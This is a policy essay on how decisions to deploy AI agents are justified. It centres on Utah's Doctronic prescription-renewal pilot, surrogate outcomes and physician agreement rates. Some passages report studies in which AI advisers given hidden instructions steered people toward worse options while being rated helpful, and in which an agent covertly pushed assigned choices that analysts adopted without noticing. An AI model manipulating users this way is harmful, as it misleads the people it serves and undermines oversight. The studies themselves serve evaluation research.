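In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi summed up the general pattern as the Iron Law of Evaluation: on average, the measured net effect of a large social programme will be zero. Taken literally, this is too strong. *The 40-year debate* (Pappas and Dent, 2021) combined 48 meta-analyses and systematic reviews of programmes for young offenders and found a small average reduction in reoffending. The correlation was −0.09, or roughly nine fewer reoffenders per 100 if about half would otherwise reoffend. But the size of the reduction varied with research quality, so weak studies may account for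 some of it.

Rossi also proposed a less famous Zinc Law: "Only those programs that are likely to fail are evaluated." It is partly a joke, but nobody pays for a trial of a programme that obviously works, so existing trials overrepresent doubtful programmes.

### Whether the trials or the programmes are to blame

*The Hubris of Social Scientists*, one of several replies to Stevenson in Vital City, a New York publication on urban policy, accepts that most programmes fail in trials but denies that social life is unusually resistant to change. Most new drugs fail too, and fewer than 2% of those that academics investigate in preclinical research reach the market. Social reformers have also had centuries to find the big, easy improvements, so the remaining ones are likely to be modest, and most trials are too small to detect modest effects. For example, early studies of health insurance, including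 trials, generally found no effect on deaths, but two later studies with samples of more than four million and nearly nine million people found that insurance saved lives.

This is a good argument against treating a null result from a small trial as proof of failure. It gives little support for skipping the trial, because staff cannot see for themselves an effect that takes millions of people to detect.

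Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* objects that Stevenson relies too heavily on a 2006 survey and that dozens of newer trials have found benefits. But a list of successes can't show how often programmes succeed without a count of the failures. The essay is more convincing when it attributes failures to poor implementation. Stevenson describes a Chicago programme that taught teenagers to think before acting. It cut arrests for violence by almost half, but its effect on later groups was close to zero, perhaps because the programme couldn't find enough good counsellors as it grew. A sound idea can still fail in most of the places that adopt it. The essay also credits trials with helping to phase out Scared Straight, but such prison visits remain in use.

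*Data In, Garbage Out*, a journalist's reply in Vital City, argues that trials measure a few chosen outcomes and miss the unexpected ones, so evaluators should also walk around and talk to people. The author did this at a Philadelphia school and was impressed by its respectful pupils and attentive teachers. Such visits can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. But the Illinois researchers also talked to people, and everyone they surveyed liked the prison tours.

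### From failed programmes to AI agents

These results suggest an argument about AI agents:

1. Plausible, well-meant interventions in people's lives often achieve nothing, and some do harm.
2. Weak studies tend to hide this.
3. Giving an AI agent a consequential role is an intervention of this kind.
4. So a plausible case backed only by weak studies is not enough to justify giving an agent such a role.

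The trials support the first premise well, but they would not support it if "often" were changed to "always". The second premise rests mainly on the comparison of 308 studies in the previous section, where reported success fell as designs improved. Scared Straight supports the second premise only in part. The 1979 film misled people because it had no comparison group. Quasi-experiments do not seem to have been misleading, since van der Put and colleagues found no significant difference between quasi-experimental results and those of the randomised trials.

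The third premise is the most open to doubt. A supplier could say that an agent is more like a dishwasher than a counsellor, because it does a defined job and anyone can check the result. Stevenson leaves room for this reply by excluding direct, mechanical effects from her claim. Nobody needs a trial to learn that food relieves hunger or that a subsidised job raises employment while the subsidy lasts. Programmes tend to disappoint in their later, less direct effects. When one US state used a lottery to give people health insurance, those who received it used more health care and had fewer bills sent to debt collectors, but researchers found no statistically significant improvement in their physical health.

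Whether an agent resembles a social programme therefore depends on how much has to happen between its action and the outcome that matters.

| Agent's task | Direct effect | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a benefits form | The office receives a complete form | The office has to approve the claim |
| Booking a hospital appointment | The patient has a slot | The patient has to turn up |
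| Finding tumours on scans | The scan has a mark on it | A doctor has to act on the mark, and treatment has to help |
| Advising someone who feels ill | The person has an answer | The person has to understand it, believe it and follow it |

The form-filling agent is like the dishwasher. If it completes forms correctly and the office approves correct forms, more people will get their money, so checking the forms may provide nearly all the evidence of benefit needed. The advice agent is more like a social programme. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models had the medical knowledge, but most of its value was lost in the conversation.

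The booking and tumour-finding agents lie in between. An organisation can easily check their direct effect, but the benefit to patients is harder to check. The number of steps in the chain is only a rough guide, because people can change their behaviour in ways the diagram doesn't show. For instance, doctors may look less carefully at scans that the agent has left unmarked.

A short causal chain also makes harm more direct. An agent that wrongly stops a benefit payment leaves a household without money immediately, even if nobody misunderstands anything. Medicine gives reason to keep trials even where the mechanism looks direct. Drugs act on the body without having to persuade anyone, which is one reason Stevenson exempts biology from her claim, yet most candidate drugs fail. Medicines regulators ask for trials because a known mechanism doesn't guarantee that a drug will help or that it will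 have no other effects. So even if the supplier is right that the agent is not a social programme, that doesn't justify accepting weak evidence.

These trials usually compared a new programme with little or nothing, so finding no effect meant that the money was wasted. An AI agent, however, often replaces staff who already do the job. If a hospital wants a booking agent because it is cheaper than clerks, finding no difference in attendance is good news, provided the study was large enough to detect a serious decline. If the hospital claims that the agent will increase attendance, it should have to show that it does, because claims of improvement have so often failed in criminal justice.

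## How decisions to deploy AI agents are justified today

Before giving an AI agent a consequential role, an organisation usually has the developer's published test results and may also have tried the agent on some of its own work. Neither kind of test usually compares what happens to people with and without the agent, and the law seldom requires that comparison.

### What developers publish

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually release a major model with a system card, a document that describes how the company tested the model and what it found. A card typically gives benchmark scores, which measure how well the model does on a fixed set of questions or tasks. It also reports tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In tests for misbehaviour, testers stage a situation to see whether the model deceives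 its user or ignores a restriction.

The same companies publish frontier safety frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Broadly, each describes capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company intends to have in place before releasing such a model.

| Evidence | What it can show | Which claim it supports |
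|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The model can do tasks like those in the test | Capable |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Whether the model could give serious help with, say, a biological attack | Not dangerous, but only as regards catastrophic misuse |
| Tests for misbehaviour | How the model acted in staged situations | Not dangerous, if the job resembles those situations |
| Safety framework | What the company intends to do about the results | None directly |

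None of this evidence shows whether an agent is beneficial in a particular role, so none of it can be placed on the Maryland scale, which rates how rigorously a study tests whether an intervention works. A safety framework comes closest to a standard of evidence because it makes a decision depend on test results, but that decision is whether to release the model at all. A model that tests show would not help a bioterrorist could still cancel a patient's urgent referral.

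A system card also usually describes a model, whereas a hospital deploys an agent, which is a model with tools, memory and instructions that other companies may have added. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public documentation on 30 widely used agents and found that only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. ChatGPT Agent's card is fairly broad, since OpenAI tested whether users could trick the agent into breaking its rules, how often it made things up, whether it treated groups fairly, and whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. But even this card covers only the agent's dangers and capabilities, not whether using it makes anyone better off.

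Developers disclosed much less about the safety of most of the other agents. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23. The researchers tried to fill in eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the 240 fields stayed empty. Enterprise agents, which automate business processes, had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. That is worrying because a company that wants an agent to handle job applications or customer accounts will probably buy an enterprise one.

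A developer may have run tests even where the AI Agent Index has an empty field. The Index's *Further Details* explains that the researchers used only public information, up to 31 December 2025, and some developers will have published more since. When the researchers asked developers for corrections, only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single domain, such as medicine. A large customer may see unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement, but the people whose claims or appointments the agent handles will not.

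Part of the problem is that no single company can do the testing. HubSpot, for example, sells a platform on which businesses build their own agents using OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform's owner can't anticipate every use, while the business can't inspect the underlying model. OpenAI has tested the model and HubSpot has tested the platform, but neither has seen the agent the business built. The business should bear the burden of proof, because only it knows what the agent's job is.

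### What deployers do

Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies said they were at least experimenting with agents. A common next step is a pilot, in which a few teams or customers use the agent for some weeks. A pilot that only counts calls and complaints does not qualify for any level on the Maryland scale. To reach level 2, it must measure outcomes before and after the agent is introduced, and to reach level 3, it must also compare them with outcomes in a similar department without the agent.

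Organisations also have the agent and staff decide the same cases, then report the percentage of decisions that match. This makes sense as a first step because it takes few resources and can be done before the agent handles real cases. But it has no Maryland level either, because it doesn't measure what happened to anyone after the decisions. The agent and staff can also agree on a wrong decision.

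Software companies often run A/B tests, which are randomised trials of two versions of a product. With enough users, an A/B test is a level 5 design, and it provides the best evidence most deployers could easily collect. But both versions may be AI agents, in which case the test compares the new agent with the old one and leaves out the clerk who might otherwise do the job. The outcome measured is usually something the software already logs, such as how quickly a conversation ended. A benefits office could therefore have level 5 evidence that its new agent shortens calls, but no evidence on whether callers got their money.

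Some organisations release agents without human review. They run the agent on a set of test cases, have another program (often a second language model) score the answers, and release the agent if the score is high enough. In a VentureBeat survey in August 2026, 56% of respondents allowed release on automated checks alone or planned to, compared with 75% in July. These figures are weak evidence of actual practice, which could be much rarer, because they include organisations that only plan to do this. The 19-point difference between the two months is also probably due to different people answering rather than a change in practice. And a company might release an agent that drafts marketing emails this way but never one that decides claims. Still, a fair number of organisations seem to regard an automated score as sufficient for at least some agents.

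### What the law requires

US federal agencies have to follow OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before deployment, an agency must test the system, assess its impact and identify the benefits it expects. Afterwards, it must monitor the system, maintain human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. OMB issued these rules in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The rules don't require a comparison group to show that the expected benefits exist, and they don't bind private companies or state governments.

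The European Union's AI Act covers more organisations and imposes duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants, score credit or decide who is eligible for public benefits. Developers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. For most of these uses, they assess their own compliance. The duties concern danger and capability, so a safe and accurate system could comply without benefiting anyone. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

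The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires trials of new drugs, but most medical AI devices reach the US market through clearance, which seldom requires a trial. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 691 devices and found data from a randomised trial in only six (under 1%). Some manufacturers may have run trials that the summaries leave out, though a company would normally want to report a good result.

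### Utah's prescription agent

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend specific state rules so that a company can try out an AI system. Doctronic, a New York start-up, got permission this way for an AI agent that renews prescriptions. The two sides signed an agreement in October 2025, and the service went live in January 2026.

The agent is meant to solve a real problem. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, notes that many patients struggle to afford a doctor's visit or to get to one. Patients who request renewals by email add unpaid work to doctors' already heavy administrative load, and many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little from year to year. Mello, who studies health law and policy at Stanford, thinks the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis rather than outright dismissal.

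The signed agreement, published as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes a renewal step by step:

1. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The agent looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a US network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If there is a more recent prescription, for instance at a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
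3. The agent asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal and sends it to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and patients must still see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes many mild ones, such as vitamins and hay fever tablets, but also antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

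In return, the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against these renewals, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Patients keep their right to sue, but TechTarget reports that Mello criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures someone. Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In May, four months after launch, the state asked it to delete that clause.

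### The evidence at launch

Doctronic's application relied mainly on one study, whose authors include the company's two founders. Across 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the AI's top diagnosis matched the board-certified clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%.

The 99.2% agreement on plans is less impressive than it sounds. Diagnoses differed in 95 visits and plans in only four, so in at least 91 visits the AI and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis but agreed on the plan. Many urgent-care complaints may get the same advice whatever the cause, or the researchers may have been generous in counting plans as aligned. More importantly, the study covered urgent care, not prescription renewals. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what is wrong with someone who has just fallen ill, while whoever renews a blood pressure drug has to notice if the patient's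 kidneys have got worse since last year, which the patient may not know.

The study is evidence of capability at a task other than renewals, and it has no level on the Maryland scale. Utah had no stronger evidence on renewals when it signed. Relying on that evidence is defensible for a pilot in which a doctor checks everything, so whether the deployment is justified depends largely on when those checks stop.

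### Three phases and no pass mark

The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the agent has acted |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The 250 in the agreement refers to patients, across all drugs together. This is a much weaker check than 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which is how some outlets, including Medical Economics (2026), reported it. The anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel are three of about 190 entries on the list, so if requests were spread evenly, only about four of the first 250 would involve any of them. The agent could leave phase one with almost no record on these drugs, where a mistake can cause a fatal bleed.

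The other disagreement is about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase. Under the agreement, physicians review every decision in phase two, and sampling begins only in phase three. The Office's director can amend these terms in writing, but in April 2026 state officials described phase two as the agreement does.

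Doctronic has to report several benchmarks before moving on, including how often the agent approves requests and how often physicians agree with it, but its agreement with the state sets no passing score for any of them. The state could see a physician agreement rate of 85% and then decide whether it passes. The Utah Department of Commerce was stricter with Legion Health, another company in the programme. It requires more than 98% agreement in Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000.

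### The first five months

Doctronic's results for the first five months came out in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the rest, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician then looked at the case. Between them, the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Of the cases the agent passed on, physicians thought it was right to do so in 69% and overly cautious in 31%.

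Those percentages have different bases, so it helps to convert them into what would happen to 100 requests:

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the agent in about 85 of 100 requests. Most disagreements were about excess caution, which takes extra time but is unlikely to hurt anyone. The third row matters most. It covers cases where the agent would have renewed a prescription that two physicians did not approve based on the information the agent had gathered. If that rate held for 1,000 requests in phase two, about 22 such renewals would reach a pharmacy before a physician looked at them. In phase three, a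 5–10% sample would include one or two of every 22.

The 97% figure also overstates physicians' agreement with the agent. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. Second physicians would presumably have queried some of the approved cases too if they had seen them. The 91% figure is fairer. Neither figure would meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, though the two companies may not measure agreement in exactly the same way.

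The 91% figure also calls for caution. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. In the agent's favour, physicians also disagree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. If that is right, no system could be expected to score much higher on this measure. The slides also announce an independent evaluation of the data, which would address the problem of the company evaluating its own agent.

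### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

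The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed. It replies that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. Officials argued that the pilot was already operating at the standard of care in that phase.

This addresses the board's worry about danger during phase one, assuming that the physicians really read each case. It doesn't justify phases two and three, which remove that protection. The department promised that the agent would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" first, and said it could cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. But those benchmarks had no numbers attached, so they would be difficult to fail.

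The board's members had raised valid points about the details. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded to concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had expressed in public. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Experts who reviewed the list before launch had removed several risky drugs but left flecainide on it. The Office also proposed that the agent ask about signs of bleeding before renewing a blood thinner and never renew a short course of steroids by itself. In the same memorandum, the Office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it proposes requiring up-to-date laboratory results for apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

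The memorandum was mainly about whether the agent should have to see a patient's full medical record. The Office decided to encourage this without requiring it. It argued that a requirement would hold the agent to a standard that several existing services don't meet. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill based on dispensing records, telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and busy clinics approve requests in batches.

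The Office was right to compare the agent with real services rather than with an ideal doctor. But it compared how much information each service has, not how often its patients come to harm. It also conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them. The agent handles long-term treatment of chronic disease, where a patient's history matters most.

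### No robust evidence of benefit

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases in which the agent and physicians disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities when a user deliberately tried to manipulate the system, though the Office judged that typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The Office wrote that it "does not yet have robust evidence" of benefit. It had only anecdotes, such as patients liking that the service was available at night or in their own language.

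The Office explained that most measures of benefit would come in later phases, once the agent had proved safer. Looking for danger first is sensible, but it means Utah will end advance checks of prescriptions before it knows whether the agent helps anyone, so patients will take on more risk for a benefit that is still hypothetical. The two benchmarks the agreement adds in phase three are patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. The agreement also provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes, and the May memorandum lists adherence (whether patients keep taking their medicine), safety and cost among the things the state is tracking.

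Neither document sets out a comparison group. The Office admits in the memorandum that it can't yet characterise safety and effectiveness with confidence, partly because patients choose whether to use the service. People who renew a prescription through a web application may be better organised than average and would perhaps have taken their pills anyway. If Doctronic's patients have better adherence than other patients in Utah, that will be level 1 evidence. Comparing Surescripts records from before and after each patient joined would make it level 2. So far, the results from Utah consist of agreement rates, incident reports and anecdotes, which don't qualify for any level.

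Both the Office and Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, cite an estimate that poor medication adherence leads to 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. This shows that the problem is large, but not that the agent reduces it. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that share includes people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals wouldn't help them.

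### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, with a physician approving every renewal. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among the state's active experiments in October 2026. The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to 12 more. The state deserves credit for the slow pace, since officials could have moved to phase two based on the May figures.

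The state has been less cautious about starting new pilots. It approved three more in October, and *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. The review process has improved in some ways since Doctronic's launch. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes a role for outside evaluators. The Utah Department of Commerce now sends each proposal to independent clinicians and then to a working group of the medical board. Under this process, the board would have had a say before Doctronic launched.

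Utah is also drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft of 24 November that sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Doctronic's three phases seem to correspond to these classes in order. The monthly 5–10% sample in phase three would not count as meaningful review under that definition, so the agent would by then hold the role alone. The fair comparison would then be with the doctors and pharmacists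 who renew prescriptions now.

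## Choosing outcomes that show help or harm

Even with the right comparator, Utah would have to choose which outcomes to compare. The results so far mostly show how often physicians agreed with the agent, and the last phase adds renewal time and patient satisfaction. A renewal could do well on all three measures and still put the patient in hospital.

Evaluators can place the possible measures on a ladder, according to how close each comes to what happens to people.

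| Rung | Example for the prescription agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Share of exam questions about medicines that the model answers correctly | Real patients leave things out |
| Agreement with experts | Share of the agent's renewals that a physician also approves | The physician may be wrong, or may be following the agent |
| Quality of decisions | Share of renewals that are right, judged against the full medical record | The patient may never take the pills |
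| What happens to people | Strokes, bleeds, hospital stays and deaths | Why the result came about |

Measures lower in the table take longer and cost more to collect, so most evaluations use only those near the top. An organisation that does this is relying on a surrogate outcome.

### When a surrogate can stand in for the real result

A surrogate is valid only if the intervention's effect on the real result runs through it. In simple cases, the total effect splits into two parts:

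effect on the real result = (effect on the surrogate × effect of the surrogate on the real result) + effect by any other route

A surrogate can correlate with the real result and still mislead, because it may have little influence on that result or because the intervention may also act by another route. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for this in 1989. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, knowing who received the intervention should not help to predict the real result.

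The classic failure of a surrogate outcome comes from cardiology. Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and by the 1980s doctors knew that patients with a lot of them were more likely to die. Doctors prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. The researchers first gave patients a drug to see if it suppressed their extra beats, and the main comparison included only patients in whom it had, so they already knew that the drugs improved the surrogate in these people.

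Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Flecainide is also the drug that experts left on the Utah agent's list and the state later proposed removing. It is still a reasonable treatment for some people whose hearts are otherwise healthy, so whoever renews it has to find out whether the patient has had a heart attack since the last prescription.

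Some surrogates work. Across many trials, drugs that lower blood pressure have generally also prevented strokes, so if a similar drug lowers blood pressure, that is fairly good evidence that it prevents strokes too. Researchers could only learn this by measuring both outcomes in the same trials, and hardly any such trials exist for AI agents. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, note that evaluators of AI systems often choose whichever outcome a digital platform already records. They ask researchers to say what evidence links that measure to people's welfare and, if the link is weak, to consider paying for better data.

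Criminologists have a related problem with rearrest, their usual measure of reoffending. Mukundan and colleagues point out that arrest records reflect surveillance, detection and recording as well as offending. Suppose 40 of every 100 people on probation reoffend, whether or not an AI agent helps to supervise them. Police catch 30% of those offenders under ordinary supervision, but 45% when officers use the agent to decide whom to visit. Rearrests rise from 12 to 18 per 100, so the agent appears to have increased reoffending by half, although it had no effect on it.

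Random assignment would not fix this, because the agent changes how much crime the police see. This was less of a problem in the trials of prison visits, since the police had no obvious reason to watch the visitors more closely than the control group. Rearrest is a fair measure only when the programme does not change how closely the police watch the people in it.

### Cases where the measures disagreed

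In the study by Bean and colleagues, models that did well on their own did little to help the people using them. The transcripts suggest that users could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

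The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the human ones. So a company can't assume that a simulation will show where real users will struggle.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. In the company's own study, it diagnosed hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine more accurately than physicians did. This task is much closer to a doctor's work than an exam is, and the system is far more capable than the 2024 models that Bean and colleagues tested. But the simulation leaves out patients who give muddled answers, skip blood tests or ignore the diagnosis. The study is strong evidence about the quality of the system's decisions when the information is reliable, but it doesn't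 show how many patients would recover sooner.

Newer evidence with human users is more encouraging, at least for users with some training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to work with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a sensible answer, so the trial doesn't show that members of the public would now do as well. It also didn't measure anything that happens after diagnosis.

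Hospitals have tested some AI systems by measuring what happens to patients. CoMET, developed at the University of Virginia, displays each patient's changing risk of sudden deterioration on a screen. In a trial covering 10,422 patient visits to an 85-bed heart ward, researchers randomly assigned which groups of beds had the display. They found no significant increase in the hours patients spent free of events such as death, emergency transfer to intensive care and emergency intubation. Staff did not have to respond to the display, so they may have seen the warnings and done nothing differently, or they may have already known what the warnings showed.

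Two similar systems did better in trials. One is an algorithm that searches nurses' notes for warning signs. In a trial summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, covering about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, in-hospital deaths were 0.55% in units with the algorithm and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients. The other is HeRO, an older display for premature babies from the same Virginia research group as CoMET. The UVA School of Nursing reports that in a trial of 3,000 babies at nine hospitals, those with the display at their bedside were 20% less likely to die. All three systems predict deterioration, but a hospital could not have told from their predictions alone which would save lives.

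However, measuring the right outcome doesn't make up for a bad comparison. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that 1.06% of ward patients had a cardiac arrest when staff acted on an AI alert, compared with 2.07% when they didn't. Of the 2,906 patients with alerts, the researchers put the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours in one group and the rest in the other. Unless they excluded such cases, a patient whose heart stopped before a doctor arrived would count as an arrest under usual care. The number of arrests was also small, roughly 15 against 31.

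Outcome measures can disagree outside medicine too, because people may complete more work with an AI agent without doing it well. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who did the same data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more to it completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate.

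Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a larger test, in which the company randomly gave 400 social scientists two months of access to its coding agent, Claude Code. Six months later, this group had begun 14% more empirical projects than the researchers without access but had not produced more papers. A social science paper can easily take years, so the extra projects may still turn into papers. Researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents did produce more research than non-adopters, but this may be because keen researchers adopt new tools sooner. Anyone who relied on that comparison would have expected a better result from the trial.

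### Why reviewers' agreement is contaminated

Utah relies most on how often the agent agrees with experts. This would be reasonable evidence if the experts reached their own conclusions first, but when they see the agent's answer before giving theirs, some of the agreement comes from the agent's influence.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of this influence, run by its authors at Anthropic. Fifty analysts trained in estimating cause and effect used Claude Code to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advice programme or end it. They had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option each analyst's agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been told to.

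The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. Only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining any of their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them.

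The trial used only one task with invented data, the analysts were new to the subject, and the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The choices also had no right answer, and people probably defer less when they can see that the agent is wrong, as a physician checking a prescription often can.

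Still, a rough calculation shows how much deference could matter. Suppose that a share *d* of reviewers' decisions simply follow the agent, and that in the rest the reviewer would agree with the agent at a rate *p*:

observed agreement = d + (1 − d) × p

In the analysts' trial, the independent agreement rate (*p*) was 50% by design, so 86% agreement means that the analysts deferred in 72% of cases (*d*). Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. If they deferred to the agent in half of cases, their independent agreement rate would be 82%. If they deferred as often as the analysts did, it would be 68%. Nobody has measured *d* for Doctronic's physicians. It could be close to zero, in which case their independent agreement rate would be close to 91%.

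According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This doesn't remove the problem, because two physicians who both rely on the agent will also agree with each other. And if both read only the answers the agent collected, neither will notice a question it failed to ask.

Utah could cheaply measure how much the agent's recommendation influences the physician. For a random sample of requests, the physician would decide before seeing the recommendation, and the state would compare how often the two agree in that sample with how often they agree in the rest. While every renewal still waits for a physician's approval, the state could also insert some recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the physicians catch. A second group of physicians would need the full medical record to find out what the agent failed to ask. These checks would make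 agreement a much better measure of decision quality.

Patient satisfaction, which Utah plans to use in phase three, has a similar weakness. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people who consulted an AI adviser about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers made the odds that people preferred that option roughly five to eight times as high. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of people still called the simplest of these advisers helpful, and 78.9% said the same of one that also used known persuasion techniques. Satisfaction ratings can show that a service is rude or confusing, but an evaluator should not use them as evidence that the advice was good.

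### An outcome set for the Utah agent

Adherence is a bad surrogate for patient benefit in a renewal service, even though it is the obvious primary outcome. The state could estimate it from how many days of medicine each patient collects, but easier renewals raise that number whether or not the medicine is still doing any good. An agent that approved every request would do very well on this measure, even when patients should have stopped taking the drug.

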